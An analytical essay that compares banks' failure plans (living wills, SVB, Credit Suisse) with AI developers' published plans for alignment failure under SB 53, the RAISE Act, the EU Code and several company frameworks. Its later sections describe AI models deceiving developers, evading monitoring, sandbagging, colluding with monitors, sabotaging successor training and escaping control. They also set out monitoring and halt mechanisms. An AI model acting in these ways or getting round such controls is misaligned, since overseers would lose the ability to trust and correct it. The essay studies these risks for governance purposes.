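The law, listed in the U.S. Code as *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies*, requires a plan for the bank's "rapid and orderly resolution" if it fails or gets into serious financial trouble. The bank must describe its ownership structure, assets, debts and contracts, name its major trading partners and identify who has a claim on the property it has pledged. It must also explain how the part that takes insured deposits is protected from the group's riskier businesses. Much of this is an inventory, which is needed because a large bank can consist of hundreds of separate companies, and in a collapse somebody has to find out within days which of them owes what to whom.

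The regulators' more detailed rule, *Resolution Plans* in the Code of Federal Regulations, bars a bank from assuming in its plan that extraordinary government support will prevent its failure. The plan must also allow for the bank failing in a severe recession, using details the Federal Reserve supplies. Under the rule, a bank is in serious trouble if losses are likely to use up nearly all its capital, if it owes more than it owns, or if it probably can't pay its bills. The board of directors must approve the plan and record the approval in the minutes, so directors have to address the subject.

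The eight largest American banks file every two years, alternating between a full plan and a shorter one on selected subjects. Other large banks file every three years. Since 2018 the requirement has generally applied to banks with at least $250 billion in assets, up from $50 billion.

Under the statute, a bank's plan doesn't bind a bankruptcy court or whoever takes over the bank when it fails, and nobody can sue because the bank departed from it. The plan mainly has to show that the bank could fail without causing others to fail, and a bank that can't show this may have to change how it does business.

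### The rejections of April 2016

A plan fails if both agencies decide that it is "not credible" or wouldn't allow an orderly bankruptcy. They then send the bank a list of deficiencies and a deadline for fixing them. If the bank misses the deadline, the agencies can make it hold more capital or cash, or restrict its growth and activities. If it still hasn't produced an acceptable plan two years after those measures begin, they can order it to sell parts of its business.

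Banks filed the first plans in 2012. Two years later, the FDIC was ready to reject several of them, but the Federal Reserve disagreed, so the banks escaped a formal rejection (American Banker, *Megabanks bomb living will tests only Citi passes*). The agencies first agreed to reject plans on 13 April 2016 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans*, 2016).

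| Bank | FDIC's finding | Federal Reserve's finding | Formal rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street, Wells Fargo | Not credible | Not credible | Yes |
| Goldman Sachs | Not credible | Weaknesses only | No |
| Morgan Stanley | Weaknesses only | Not credible | No |
| Citigroup | Shortcomings only | Shortcomings only | No |

At least one agency therefore considered seven of the eight plans unworkable, but only five banks faced a threat of penalties. *Fed, FDIC, and "Not Credible" Resolution Plans* (Grosshandler, Krimminger and O'Neal, 2016) notes that the agencies could not agree on the other two. Requiring agreement protects a bank from one agency's mistake, but it also means that a bank can avoid sanctions when only one agency finds its plan unworkable.

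The five banks had until 1 October to fix their deficiencies. JPMorgan Chase, for instance, had to improve its estimates of how much cash its main subsidiaries would need. All eight banks had flaws to correct, and the agencies postponed the next full plans by a year to July 2017 (Ryan, 2016, *Agencies' Resolution Plan Feedback*). The agencies also published their letters to the banks. Congress's audit office, the GAO, had warned that secrecy could "undermine public and market confidence" in the plans, according to FindKnowDo's *Federal Reserve and FDIC Explain Recent Resolution Planning Determinations*.

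By December 2016, four of the five banks had satisfied the agencies. Wells Fargo had not, so the agencies barred it from setting up new international banking entities or buying non-bank companies. They lifted the restrictions in April 2017, after accepting a revised plan. Regulators could impose this penalty on a huge bank without endangering it.

### Paying for a failure in advance

Most of the largest American banks plan to put only their parent company into bankruptcy if they fail. The subsidiaries that take deposits and trade with other banks would stay open. This strategy, called single point of entry, works only if the parent's investors can absorb the losses.

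In a hypothetical example, a banking subsidiary has $1,000 billion in assets. It owes $880 billion to depositors and other outsiders and $60 billion to its parent, which leaves $60 billion of capital. The parent raised its money by selling $60 billion of shares and $60 billion of long-term bonds. If the subsidiary loses $70 billion, its assets fall to $930 billion while its debts remain $940 billion, so it is insolvent.

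The parent then cancels the $60 billion that the subsidiary owes it. The subsidiary's debts drop to $880 billion, it has $50 billion of capital again, and it can open the next morning. The parent goes bankrupt because it owes its bondholders $60 billion and owns a subsidiary worth only $50 billion. Its shareholders lose everything. Its bondholders lose $10 billion and end up with a claim on a working bank. The depositors lose nothing.

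Regulators therefore make the biggest banks issue enough of this debt while they are healthy, since nobody would buy it from a failing bank. Under a 2015 standard from the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central banks, a bank's capital and loss-absorbing debt must together equal at least 18 per cent of its assets, weighted by risk. Banks can't count ordinary deposits towards this minimum.

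Besides capital, the bank needs cash on the day of the bankruptcy, because customers may withdraw their money and trading partners may demand more collateral. It therefore has to estimate how much cash each important subsidiary would need, put some of it there beforehand and keep the rest ready to send. Deciding where to put it is difficult, because cash in a London subsidiary may not be available in New York when the trouble starts there. Banks also sign contracts that oblige the parent to support its subsidiaries, so that its directors make this decision before a crisis.

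Moore & Van Allen's *A lighter supervisory touch but not a lower bar* describes exercises in which the eight largest banks showed that they could sell assets faster, delay less important payments and draw on backup sources of cash. Banks can therefore be much better equipped to carry out their living wills than oil companies were to carry out their spill plans, and regulators can check at least some of these capabilities before a crisis.

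### Whether living wills changed the banks

Lenders charge a big bank less when they expect the government to rescue it. If living wills make them think the government is more likely to let the bank fail, they should charge more. In a 2018 study, the economists Nicola Cetorelli and James Traina compared banks that had to file living wills with a weighted combination of other banks that had behaved similarly before the rule. They estimated that the requirement raised a bank's yearly cost of capital by 0.22 percentage points, or about a tenth of its funding costs.

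The increase was larger for banks that already looked more important to the financial system and came mostly from shareholders demanding higher returns. The cost of deposits hardly changed, which makes sense because insured depositors faced no new risk. Cetorelli and Traina interpreted the result as a reduction of about $42 billion a year in the hidden subsidy from taxpayers.

It is hard to be sure that the living wills did this, because the same banks also faced new capital rules and stress tests in those years, and a comparison with smaller banks can't fully separate the effects. The Financial Stability Board's 2021 evaluation of the reforms as a whole found that big banks had become more resilient and that investors expected fewer rescues, but it didn't isolate the effect of the plans either. It is clearer that living wills made funding more expensive than that they made banks take less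 risk.

### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had $209 billion in assets, so its parent company was too small to need a section 165(d) plan. The bank itself fell under a separate FDIC rule, which requires large insured banks to explain how the FDIC could take them over. The FDIC released the public parts of 21 such plans in January 2023, a month after they were due (FDIC, 2023). When SVB failed in March, the FDIC hadn't finished its first review of those plans, according to the American Banker opinion piece *Bank resolution planning should promote preparedness not paperwork*.

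The FDIC had its own plan for the failure of large regional banks, but it assumed far more time than the agency got. According to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024), the FDIC expected to put a bank on watch between 18 and 9 months before its failure, monitor it closely for the next six months and spend the last 90 days preparing the takeover. SVB had been on the watch list for 323 days when the FDIC learned on 9 March that it might fail, and it failed the next day. The FDIC had two days' notice for Signature Bank, which failed on 12 March. First Republic did not fail until 1 May, but the FDIC began looking for a buyer only four days earlier.

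The FDIC first moved SVB's insured deposits into a temporary bank. But most of the money at SVB was above the insurance limit, and customers of other banks were starting to withdraw their deposits. On 12 March the government announced that it would protect all depositors at SVB and Signature, using a "systemic risk exception" that frees the FDIC from its duty to choose the cheapest way of dealing with a failed bank. The government was treating SVB's failure as a danger to the financial system, although Congress had decided five years earlier that a bank of its size didn't need the plan meant for banks that posed such a danger.

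The FDIC then put SVB's deposits and nearly all its assets into a bridge bank, which the agency runs while it looks for a buyer. It sold most of the business to First Citizens on 26 March. Bridge banks were expensive to run. Travis Hill, then the FDIC's acting chairman, compared them to a "melting ice cube" because they lose value as customers keep leaving. In *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*, Hill (2025) adds that the FDIC took on $273 billion of the three failed banks' borrowing from the Federal Reserve. The penalty interest alone cost roughly $1 billion.

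The inspector general concluded that the FDIC's readiness was "not sufficiently mature". It had too few suitable staff and computer systems, and it hadn't trained key people or held enough exercises across its divisions. The FDIC accepted all 11 of the report's recommendations. In its own review in April 2023, the Federal Reserve blamed SVB's managers for neglecting basic risks and its own supervisors for not forcing them to act. A company's failure plan is of limited use if the agency that has to carry it out hasn't read it. Still, the FDIC's planning had some value, since it did find buyers for all three banks.

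### Credit Suisse, the same month

Credit Suisse was a better test of living wills because it was one of the global banks regulators designed them for. It had filed a plan in the United States, and the Swiss authorities had prepared a plan for a bail-in, which would have turned its loss-absorbing bonds into shares to give the bank new capital without taxpayers' money.

The Swiss authorities didn't use the emergency plan for Credit Suisse. Instead, on 19 March 2023, the government announced that a rival, UBS, would buy the bank for about 3 billion Swiss francs, with emergency central bank loans and a state guarantee against some of the losses. The authorities wiped out about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds, but most of its loss-absorbing debt survived, and shareholders still got something. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said that following the emergency plan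 would probably have set off an international financial crisis.

Exchanging the bonds for shares might also have broken US securities law, because American investors held some of the bonds. Hill warns that if regulators can't be sure of bailing in such debt, the single-point strategy is in doubt. In the example above, the $60 billion of bonds would exist, but nobody could make the bondholders take the loss. In 2025, two years after the bank had needed an answer, an international task force chaired by the FDIC took up the issue.

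The Financial Stability Board reviewed the case in October 2023 and concluded that the international framework was sound and that the prepared plan had been a workable alternative to the sale. Its members had designed that framework, so its verdict isn't entirely independent. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry in 2024 mostly blamed the bank's management, but also criticised the regulator for letting the bank hold less capital than the normal rules required. The plan may have helped the government a little in its negotiations with UBS by giving it some alternative to a sale. Even so, when a really big bank needed a bail-in for the first time, the authorities thought their own plan was too dangerous to use.

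### Closing while there is still money

Since October 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has required smaller banks and building societies to prepare for a solvent exit. In a solvent exit, a firm stops taking deposits, repays or transfers the ones it has, and gives up its licence while it can still pay everyone it owes. Similar rules for insurers took effect in June 2026.

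Each firm writes an exit analysis in ordinary times and updates it at least every three years. The analysis covers the signs that the firm should consider exiting, the steps it would take, the likely obstacles, the cost and who would decide. If an exit becomes a reasonable prospect, the firm has about a month to turn the analysis into a detailed plan. The exit has a clear end point, which is when the firm no longer has any deposits.

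Of the rules described here, this one comes closest to requiring a plan for what to do if a strategy fails. A small bank might need such a plan simply because its business no longer makes money and no one wants to buy it. Its managers then have to act while the bank can still afford to close, which is also when it is easiest to argue for staying open another year. The rules are too new for anyone to know whether managers will act on the warning signs they have written down.

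### American regulators ask for less

In the United States, regulators have been cutting back these requirements. In April 2025 the FDIC stopped asking insured banks to analyse hypothetical failures and suspended the credibility test for their plans. These changes affected only the FDIC's own rule, which had applied to SVB, and not section 165(d). In June 2026 the FDIC proposed making them permanent. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026), the proposal would remove more than half of the required content and exempt 16 of the 48 banks covered. It would also remove the enforcement provision, and banks would no longer publish any part of their submissions.

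Hill's reasons are quite good. He thinks a quick sale over a weekend is usually the best outcome, and buyers need accurate information to make an offer. He finds it more useful for a bank to be able to produce a current list of key employees on the day it fails than to have a list in an old plan. BP's spill plan, which listed a wildlife expert who had died, supports his view. The FDIC also wants to test how fast banks can fill an online data room for buyers. Banks could fail this test, and those that pass would have their insurance charges adjusted.

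The section 165(d) plans are getting a lighter review too. In May 2026 the agencies found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the plans of the eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026). In every earlier round, the agencies had criticized at least some of the eight American banks' plans, as the law firm Moore & Van Allen points out. The plans may have improved, but the firm also sees signs of deregulation and staff shortages at the agencies.

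Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, another bank regulator, thought the letters still asked for too much. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback* (2026) reports that he abstained when the FDIC's board voted on them. He argues that a real failure would probably look very different from any prepared plan, and the OCC has dropped its guidelines on how banks should plan to recover from severe stress. Hill said in *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters* that the FDIC was also re-evaluating many aspects of how it prepares for a large bank's failure.

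The case for shorter plans depends on the FDIC taking over a failed bank. The agency's staff can work out a strategy if the bank supplies the data. But the bank's own managers then no longer have to imagine the bank failing and explain what would follow, which was one of the few things that made them think about failure. The argument is weaker still for AI, because no agency is prepared to run a developer whose alignment method has failed. The company's own staff would have to carry out most of the plan, so they would need to have written it.

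### What AI laws require

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, protects its models from theft and responds to serious incidents. It must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, developers can follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's safety duties.

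| Rule | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Who can act | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU Code of Practice and AI Act | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European Commission | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

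SB 53 comes close to addressing failed alignment. The critical safety incidents it defines include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers must report such incidents to the state and have a process for responding to them, but the law doesn't require them to say what they would do if retraining didn't fix the model, or if every later model had the same problem.

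The EU code goes further by requiring developers to set levels of risk in advance and decide which they would accept. Loss of control is one of the four risks they must consider. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must take appropriate measures, such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model. These rules cover a single dangerous model fairly well, but neither the code nor the two state laws require a developer to plan for its whole approach to alignment failing.

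On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written for these rules and is separate from its older, broader voluntary framework. The document serves as OpenAI's published framework in California and as a summary of its framework for the EU. It defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and divides the risk into three tiers. A model in the second tier can reliably evade many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. In the third, it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and its developer can no longer rule out that it is escaping control.

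These tiers could be triggers for a failure plan. But OpenAI calls most of them exploratory, and it uses a "holistic judgment" of the evidence to decide whether a model has reached one. A further problem with the third tier is that the better a model is at hiding what it does, the less its developer can learn from testing it. OpenAI partly allows for this by treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out, and says it has already done so in some cases.

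The framework has no separate response for each tier. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model unless further safeguards reduce the risk enough. OpenAI also has an internal plan for incidents, under which staff investigate the cause, contain the problem and look for a lasting fix. It records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might stop being valid, which is useful and close to writing a trigger. The framework has no plan for the case in which no safeguard works. It sets aside no money or staff for a different approach to alignment, and it includes no condition for ending a halt and no rehearsal of one.

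No regulator has to approve a developer's framework. Under SB 53 the attorney general can sue a developer that publishes nothing, makes false statements about its risks or breaks its own framework, which gives a company some reason to promise only what it is sure to do. In 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC rejected some large banks' plans for their own failure as not credible. An official who thinks a framework covers all the required subjects but wouldn't work has no similar power. New York's new office will have colleagues with experience of failing companies, because it will sit in the Department of Financial Services, which closed Signature Bank, but it won't approve frameworks before developers release their models.

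The European Commission has the strongest powers. Its AI Office receives the full framework, including parts the public doesn't see, and can assess whether a developer is keeping to the code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, impose fines and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It could probably use these powers to make a developer replace an inadequate framework, but it would be enforcing the AI Act, and a developer can comply with the Act without having a plan for its alignment method failing. For now, OpenAI's legal staff decide which updates its framework needs, and two of the company's own boards oversee the important ones.

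## What AI developers say they will do if alignment fails

No law requires AI developers to plan for their alignment methods failing, so any such plan is voluntary. Companies made the broadest promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each signatory agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to explain what it would do if a model reached them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds.

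The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* had already suggested that developers be prepared to pause if they lacked the right safeguards. At Seoul, companies turned that suggestion into a commitment, which OpenAI (2025) reaffirmed before the next summit. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them. The signatories also didn't settle who would order a halt or what would end it, leaving those details to their own frameworks.

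### A bad model or a bad method

If a developer finds that its new model lies to its testers, the developer can withdraw the model, go back to the previous one, look for whatever in the training rewarded lying, and train again. Most developers have some version of this plan. The plan assumes that the training method is sound and that something went wrong in applying it.

A worse possibility is that the method works on today's models but not on more capable ones. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that people, or other models, judge to be good, which works while the judges can tell good work from bad. When nobody can properly check a model's work, the judges reward whatever looks good, and the model may learn to produce work that only looks good. Developers hope that AI assistants will help the judges keep up, but assistants trained the same way may have the same fault.

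Retraining would then help little, because the new model might pass more tests without being more trustworthy. The company could still safely go back to an earlier model, but it would have no way to make a better one. Its plan would have to cover what evidence would show that the method had failed (perhaps the same fault returning in several models after several fixes), whether to stop building more capable models, and what its researchers would work on instead.

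### Anthropic

Anthropic came closest to describing this case in its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, which set out three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely enough to make advanced AI safe. In the intermediate one, making it safe takes a great deal of scientific work. In the pessimistic one, the problem is essentially unsolvable, so nobody should build very advanced AI.

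In the pessimistic scenario, Anthropic saw its role as collecting evidence that safety techniques could not prevent a catastrophe and "sounding the alarm" so that the world's institutions could act. If things were nearly that bad, it thought people might halt AI progress while they worked on safety. It warned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed, so developers should assume they could be in a pessimistic world until they had good evidence otherwise.

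That outlines a plan for what to do if the whole method fails. But Anthropic didn't say how much evidence would be enough, who would decide, or at what point it would stop its own work. The essay described the company's outlook, and its binding promises were supposed to come in its safety framework, which followed six months later.

The current version of that framework is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July. One of its thresholds concerns "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A system reaches this threshold when people rely on it heavily and it has extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to pursue goals on its own and to deceive. The test is whether such a system could plausibly carry out sabotage that would irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to matter first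 inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

This trigger is sensible because it applies before anyone has caught a model misbehaving. The action Anthropic promises is weaker. It will describe its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk in public Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. If it believes the benefits justify the risks, it must also explain why.

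Anthropic also recommends a more demanding standard for the whole industry, in which a developer whose models reach the threshold should make a "strong argument" that the models will not carry out such sabotage. At first, the argument can be simple and rest mainly on what the models can't do. As that becomes harder to defend, the developer would also need some mix of restricted access, code review, internal monitoring and evidence that its models have no tendency to deceive people.

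Such an argument is a kind of safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. Sam Bowman of Anthropic describes an early attempt at one for AI in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. His team identified nine pathways by which a misaligned model might cause serious harm. The team then defended a few dozen small claims about the model and the monitoring, and wrote a couple of pages on each pathway to show why the risk was low.

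Breaking the argument up like this makes it easier for outsiders to find a weak step and for a developer to recognise failure, since a developer that can't defend one of the nine pathways knows where the problem is. But Anthropic's policy doesn't commit the company to any particular response if the argument fails. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation but doesn't guarantee it, partly because models may become able to detect and manipulate tests.

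Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped this commitment mainly because of what competitors might do. The current policy (Anthropic, 2026) is less firm, with a statement that the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate, as any company is without a policy.

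The people with the most reason to believe in the company's approach usually judge whether it is working. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. They then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors. The board and the trust have to approve the decision only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks other developers are already creating.

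Anthropic has some protection against wishful thinking by its leaders. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted Risk Report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Outside reviewers must examine a report if it covers models that can automate AI research and its public version omits information that matters to the assessment. The trust can also ask for a review at other times.

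The policy is most thoughtful about models that could do most of a company's research. Anthropic writes that AI systems at that stage might produce much of the analysis behind a safety argument and be good at manipulating evidence, so anyone making the argument should consider that much of the key evidence could be suspect. This is the right worry about a failed alignment method. But a developer that follows the advice may well conclude that it can't tell whether its models are safe, and the policy doesn't settle what it should do then.

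### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, it promises safeguards during development too, because such a model could do harm without being released.

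In cybersecurity, for instance, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. In AI research, one sign of a Critical model would be that it had cut the time needed to produce a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, and kept this up for several months.

For all three, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. When it published the framework in April 2025, it wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time that the company had yet to figure out its response.

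The gap has some advantages. The default is to stop if OpenAI reaches the threshold without having done the work, so the company has a reason to do it early. An instruction to halt is also much clearer than a promise to reassess.

The drawback is that OpenAI writes its own condition for ending the halt, possibly during the halt. By then it knows what the model can do, what it loses with each week of delay and which safeguards its engineers can already build. It is therefore likely to write a standard it can meet, whereas one it had written in 2025 could have proved impossible to meet in 2026. This can happen without bad faith, since people naturally look for solutions among the tools they have.

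Read literally, the clause would even let development resume as soon as OpenAI had written the safeguards down. Elsewhere, though, the framework requires the safeguards to sufficiently minimise the risk, so OpenAI presumably has to put them in place as well. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether the safeguards meet this requirement and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI first judged a model to be Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), and announced in the same post that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

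Like most capability thresholds, these three measure what a model can do, not whether it is misaligned, so a model that deceived its developer but stayed below all three wouldn't trigger the halt.

OpenAI treats misalignment mostly as something that could undermine its safeguards. Its "research categories" are abilities that it studies but doesn't consider ready for formal thresholds. One is undermining safeguards, which a model might do by deceiving people, colluding with the models that monitor it or planting weaknesses in safety software. If a model at the High level or above shows this tendency, OpenAI's argument for its safeguards has to hold despite it. Another category is sandbagging, when a model does worse on a safety test than in real use. If OpenAI can't work around the sandbagging, it should assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

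The framework also lists five claims that could support the safety of a possibly misaligned model:

- It can't carry out harmful tasks on its own.
- It reliably applies human values in new situations.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule out serious harm.
- People and other AI systems would detect and stop harmful actions.
- It has no access to the channels it would need to cause harm.

Only the second and third depend on alignment having worked. If they failed, OpenAI could still rely on the other three, at least for a while. Researchers call this approach control. The developer limits and monitors a model so that it can't do much damage even if it is misaligned. This may be enough for a moderately capable model, but it becomes less effective as models improve. A more capable model can do more on its own and is better at hiding what it does, and the company gains more by giving it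 wide access.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) makes this fallback much more precise. It describes a monitoring system for training runs and tests in which the company's stronger models use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

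If OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This rightly puts the burden of proof on continuing the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it covers.

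In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a fuller outline of its precautions that follows a model from research to release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI can stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction. OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically.

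These are good plans for one misbehaving model. OpenAI knows it needs something broader, and said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework and extend its approach beyond that framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The paper calls full safety cases an aspiration for now, and OpenAI is still writing the framework that would make the practice official.

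A rule like that could eventually become a trigger for responding to the larger failure. If OpenAI couldn't write an acceptable safety case for run after run, it would have fairly strong evidence against its method. It hasn't yet said how many failures would trigger a response, or what it would do with its researchers and computers in the meantime.

OpenAI's "superalignment" team illustrates how easily a company can cut resources for a problem it doesn't have yet. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 because, it said, existing techniques relied on human supervision and would not work for systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The team lasted less than a year. Both of its leaders left in May 2024, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

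### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* contains one of the few triggers for action that directly concern alignment failure. The third version, from September 2025, includes two levels of "instrumental reasoning", roughly a model's ability to work out and pursue steps towards a goal of its own. A model reaches the first level when it is stealthy enough and understands its situation well enough that, without extra safeguards, Google DeepMind couldn't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google DeepMind would respond with automated monitoring, for example of the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

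At the second level, Google DeepMind can't rule this out even with the monitoring. That is close to a description of control failing as a fallback, but Google DeepMind is still researching what to do about it. OpenAI hasn't written its Critical safeguards either, but unlike Google DeepMind, it promises to halt in the meantime.

The company gives a much fuller account of its technical approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, an April 2025 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues. The paper defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that matches at least the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks. It describes two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers should try to train an aligned model and also protect themselves in case it is misaligned anyway.

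The first line of defense depends heavily on "amplified oversight", using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In one version, two copies of a model debate an answer and point out each other's mistakes, and a person decides which is right. The hope is that judging an argument is easier than solving the problem. The second line treats the model like an employee who might be working for an enemy. The model gets only the access it needs, monitors check what it does, and a person reviews unusual actions.

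Because it has two lines of defense, the plan covers the case where alignment training fails in a particular model. Whether it would still work if the training method itself failed depends on the paper's assumptions, which Shah and his colleagues state openly. They expect AI to keep developing within the current approach and its abilities to grow fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power and research. If so, developers can test their safeguards on each generation of models and notice problems before they become catastrophic.

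If abilities jump suddenly, or if debate turns out to favour the more persuasive side over the correct one, developers could lose both lines of defence at about the same time. Shah and his colleagues describe their work as a research agenda with many open problems, and they concentrate on techniques that developers could apply quickly. They also think slower approaches, such as mathematical proofs about AI systems, are worth pursuing. That is a reasonable hedge for the field, but it isn't a plan for the company, because nothing specifies when Google DeepMind would switch to those approaches or how advanced they would need to be by then.

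### Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 says the company will stop developing a model and restrict access to a small group of experts if the model would uniquely enable one of the catastrophes on Meta's list and the company can't reduce the risk. The list covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so the rule is about people misusing a model. It would apply to a model that turned against its developer only if the model had one of these abilities. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta has since weakened its pledge to pause.

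xAI, the developer of the Grok models, did include loss of control in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, and gave a number. It used a test called MASK, which measures how often a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise appears to believe. To be fit for release, a model had to lie in fewer than half of the cases. A numerical threshold is easy to check, which is rare in these documents. This one is very lenient, though, and a model that rarely lies under pressure on a public test could still sabotage its developer's work. xAI also listed emergency measures, including shutting a system down temporarily.

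Microsoft promised in its February 2025 framework to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently reduce, until its safeguards were adequate. In September 2026 it published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which sets out how its models should behave. They must put human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, accept being shut down, and fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

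Microsoft's draft code would make failure easier to spot, since a model that resists a shutdown has plainly broken it. But the code describes how a successfully aligned model would behave. If training failed, the model might not follow the code, and Microsoft would need a plan that didn't depend on the model's cooperation. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

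### The plans side by side

The table compares these documents with the six parts of a usable plan. It covers only what the companies have published about dangerous or misaligned models. Some companies may have more detailed private plans.

| Document | Trigger | Action | Authority | Means | End condition | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy of July 2026 | AI that could plausibly commit serious sabotage | Report the risk, consider pausing | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Public research goals, no reserve | None for a voluntary pause | None for a pause |
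| OpenAI, framework of April 2025 | Critical capability | Halt development | Leadership, advised by a safety committee | No reserve | OpenAI has specified safeguards | None for a halt |
| OpenAI, monitoring rules of August 2026 | Alert that staff can't dismiss within 30 minutes | Pause the activity | Safety, security and research teams | Computing power for monitoring | Not given | Simulated attacks on the barriers |
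| Google DeepMind, framework of September 2025 | AI that could undermine human control | Monitor it; beyond that, research | Internal safety councils | No reserve | Not given for the higher level | Not given |
| Meta, framework of February 2025 | Catastrophic cyber or weapons ability | Stop development | Senior leaders | No reserve | Risk reduced | Not given |
| xAI, framework of August 2025 | Lying in at least half of test cases | Don't release | Designated "risk owners" | No reserve | Better score | Not given |
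| Microsoft, framework of February 2025 | Risk it can't reduce enough | Pause development and deployment | Executives | No reserve | Safeguards catch up | Not given |

OpenAI's monitoring is the most complete row. It deals with the smallest failure, a single run that has gone wrong, and it resembles the hospital's plan for losing its records because everybody expects normal work to resume. The plans become vaguer as the failure gets bigger. Anthropic's 2023 essay is still the nearest thing to a plan for a method that doesn't scale, and it would fill only the action column, one of six.

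Almost none of these plans address how the developer would pay for a halt. A developer that halted its main work for a year would still have to pay its staff and its suppliers of computing power, while its income might fall as customers moved to newer models. None of these companies has published an estimate of how long it could afford to stop. Without one, a company that sincerely promises to halt may find that it can afford to do so for only a few weeks.

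### What outsiders think of the plans

The Future of Life Institute grades developers on "existential safety", which includes whether they have a credible strategy for controlling AI at or above human level. None of the eight companies in the December 2025 edition of its index scored above a D in this area, and no company did in the previous edition. The best overall grade was a C+, so the companies did worse on existential safety than on most other aspects of safety.

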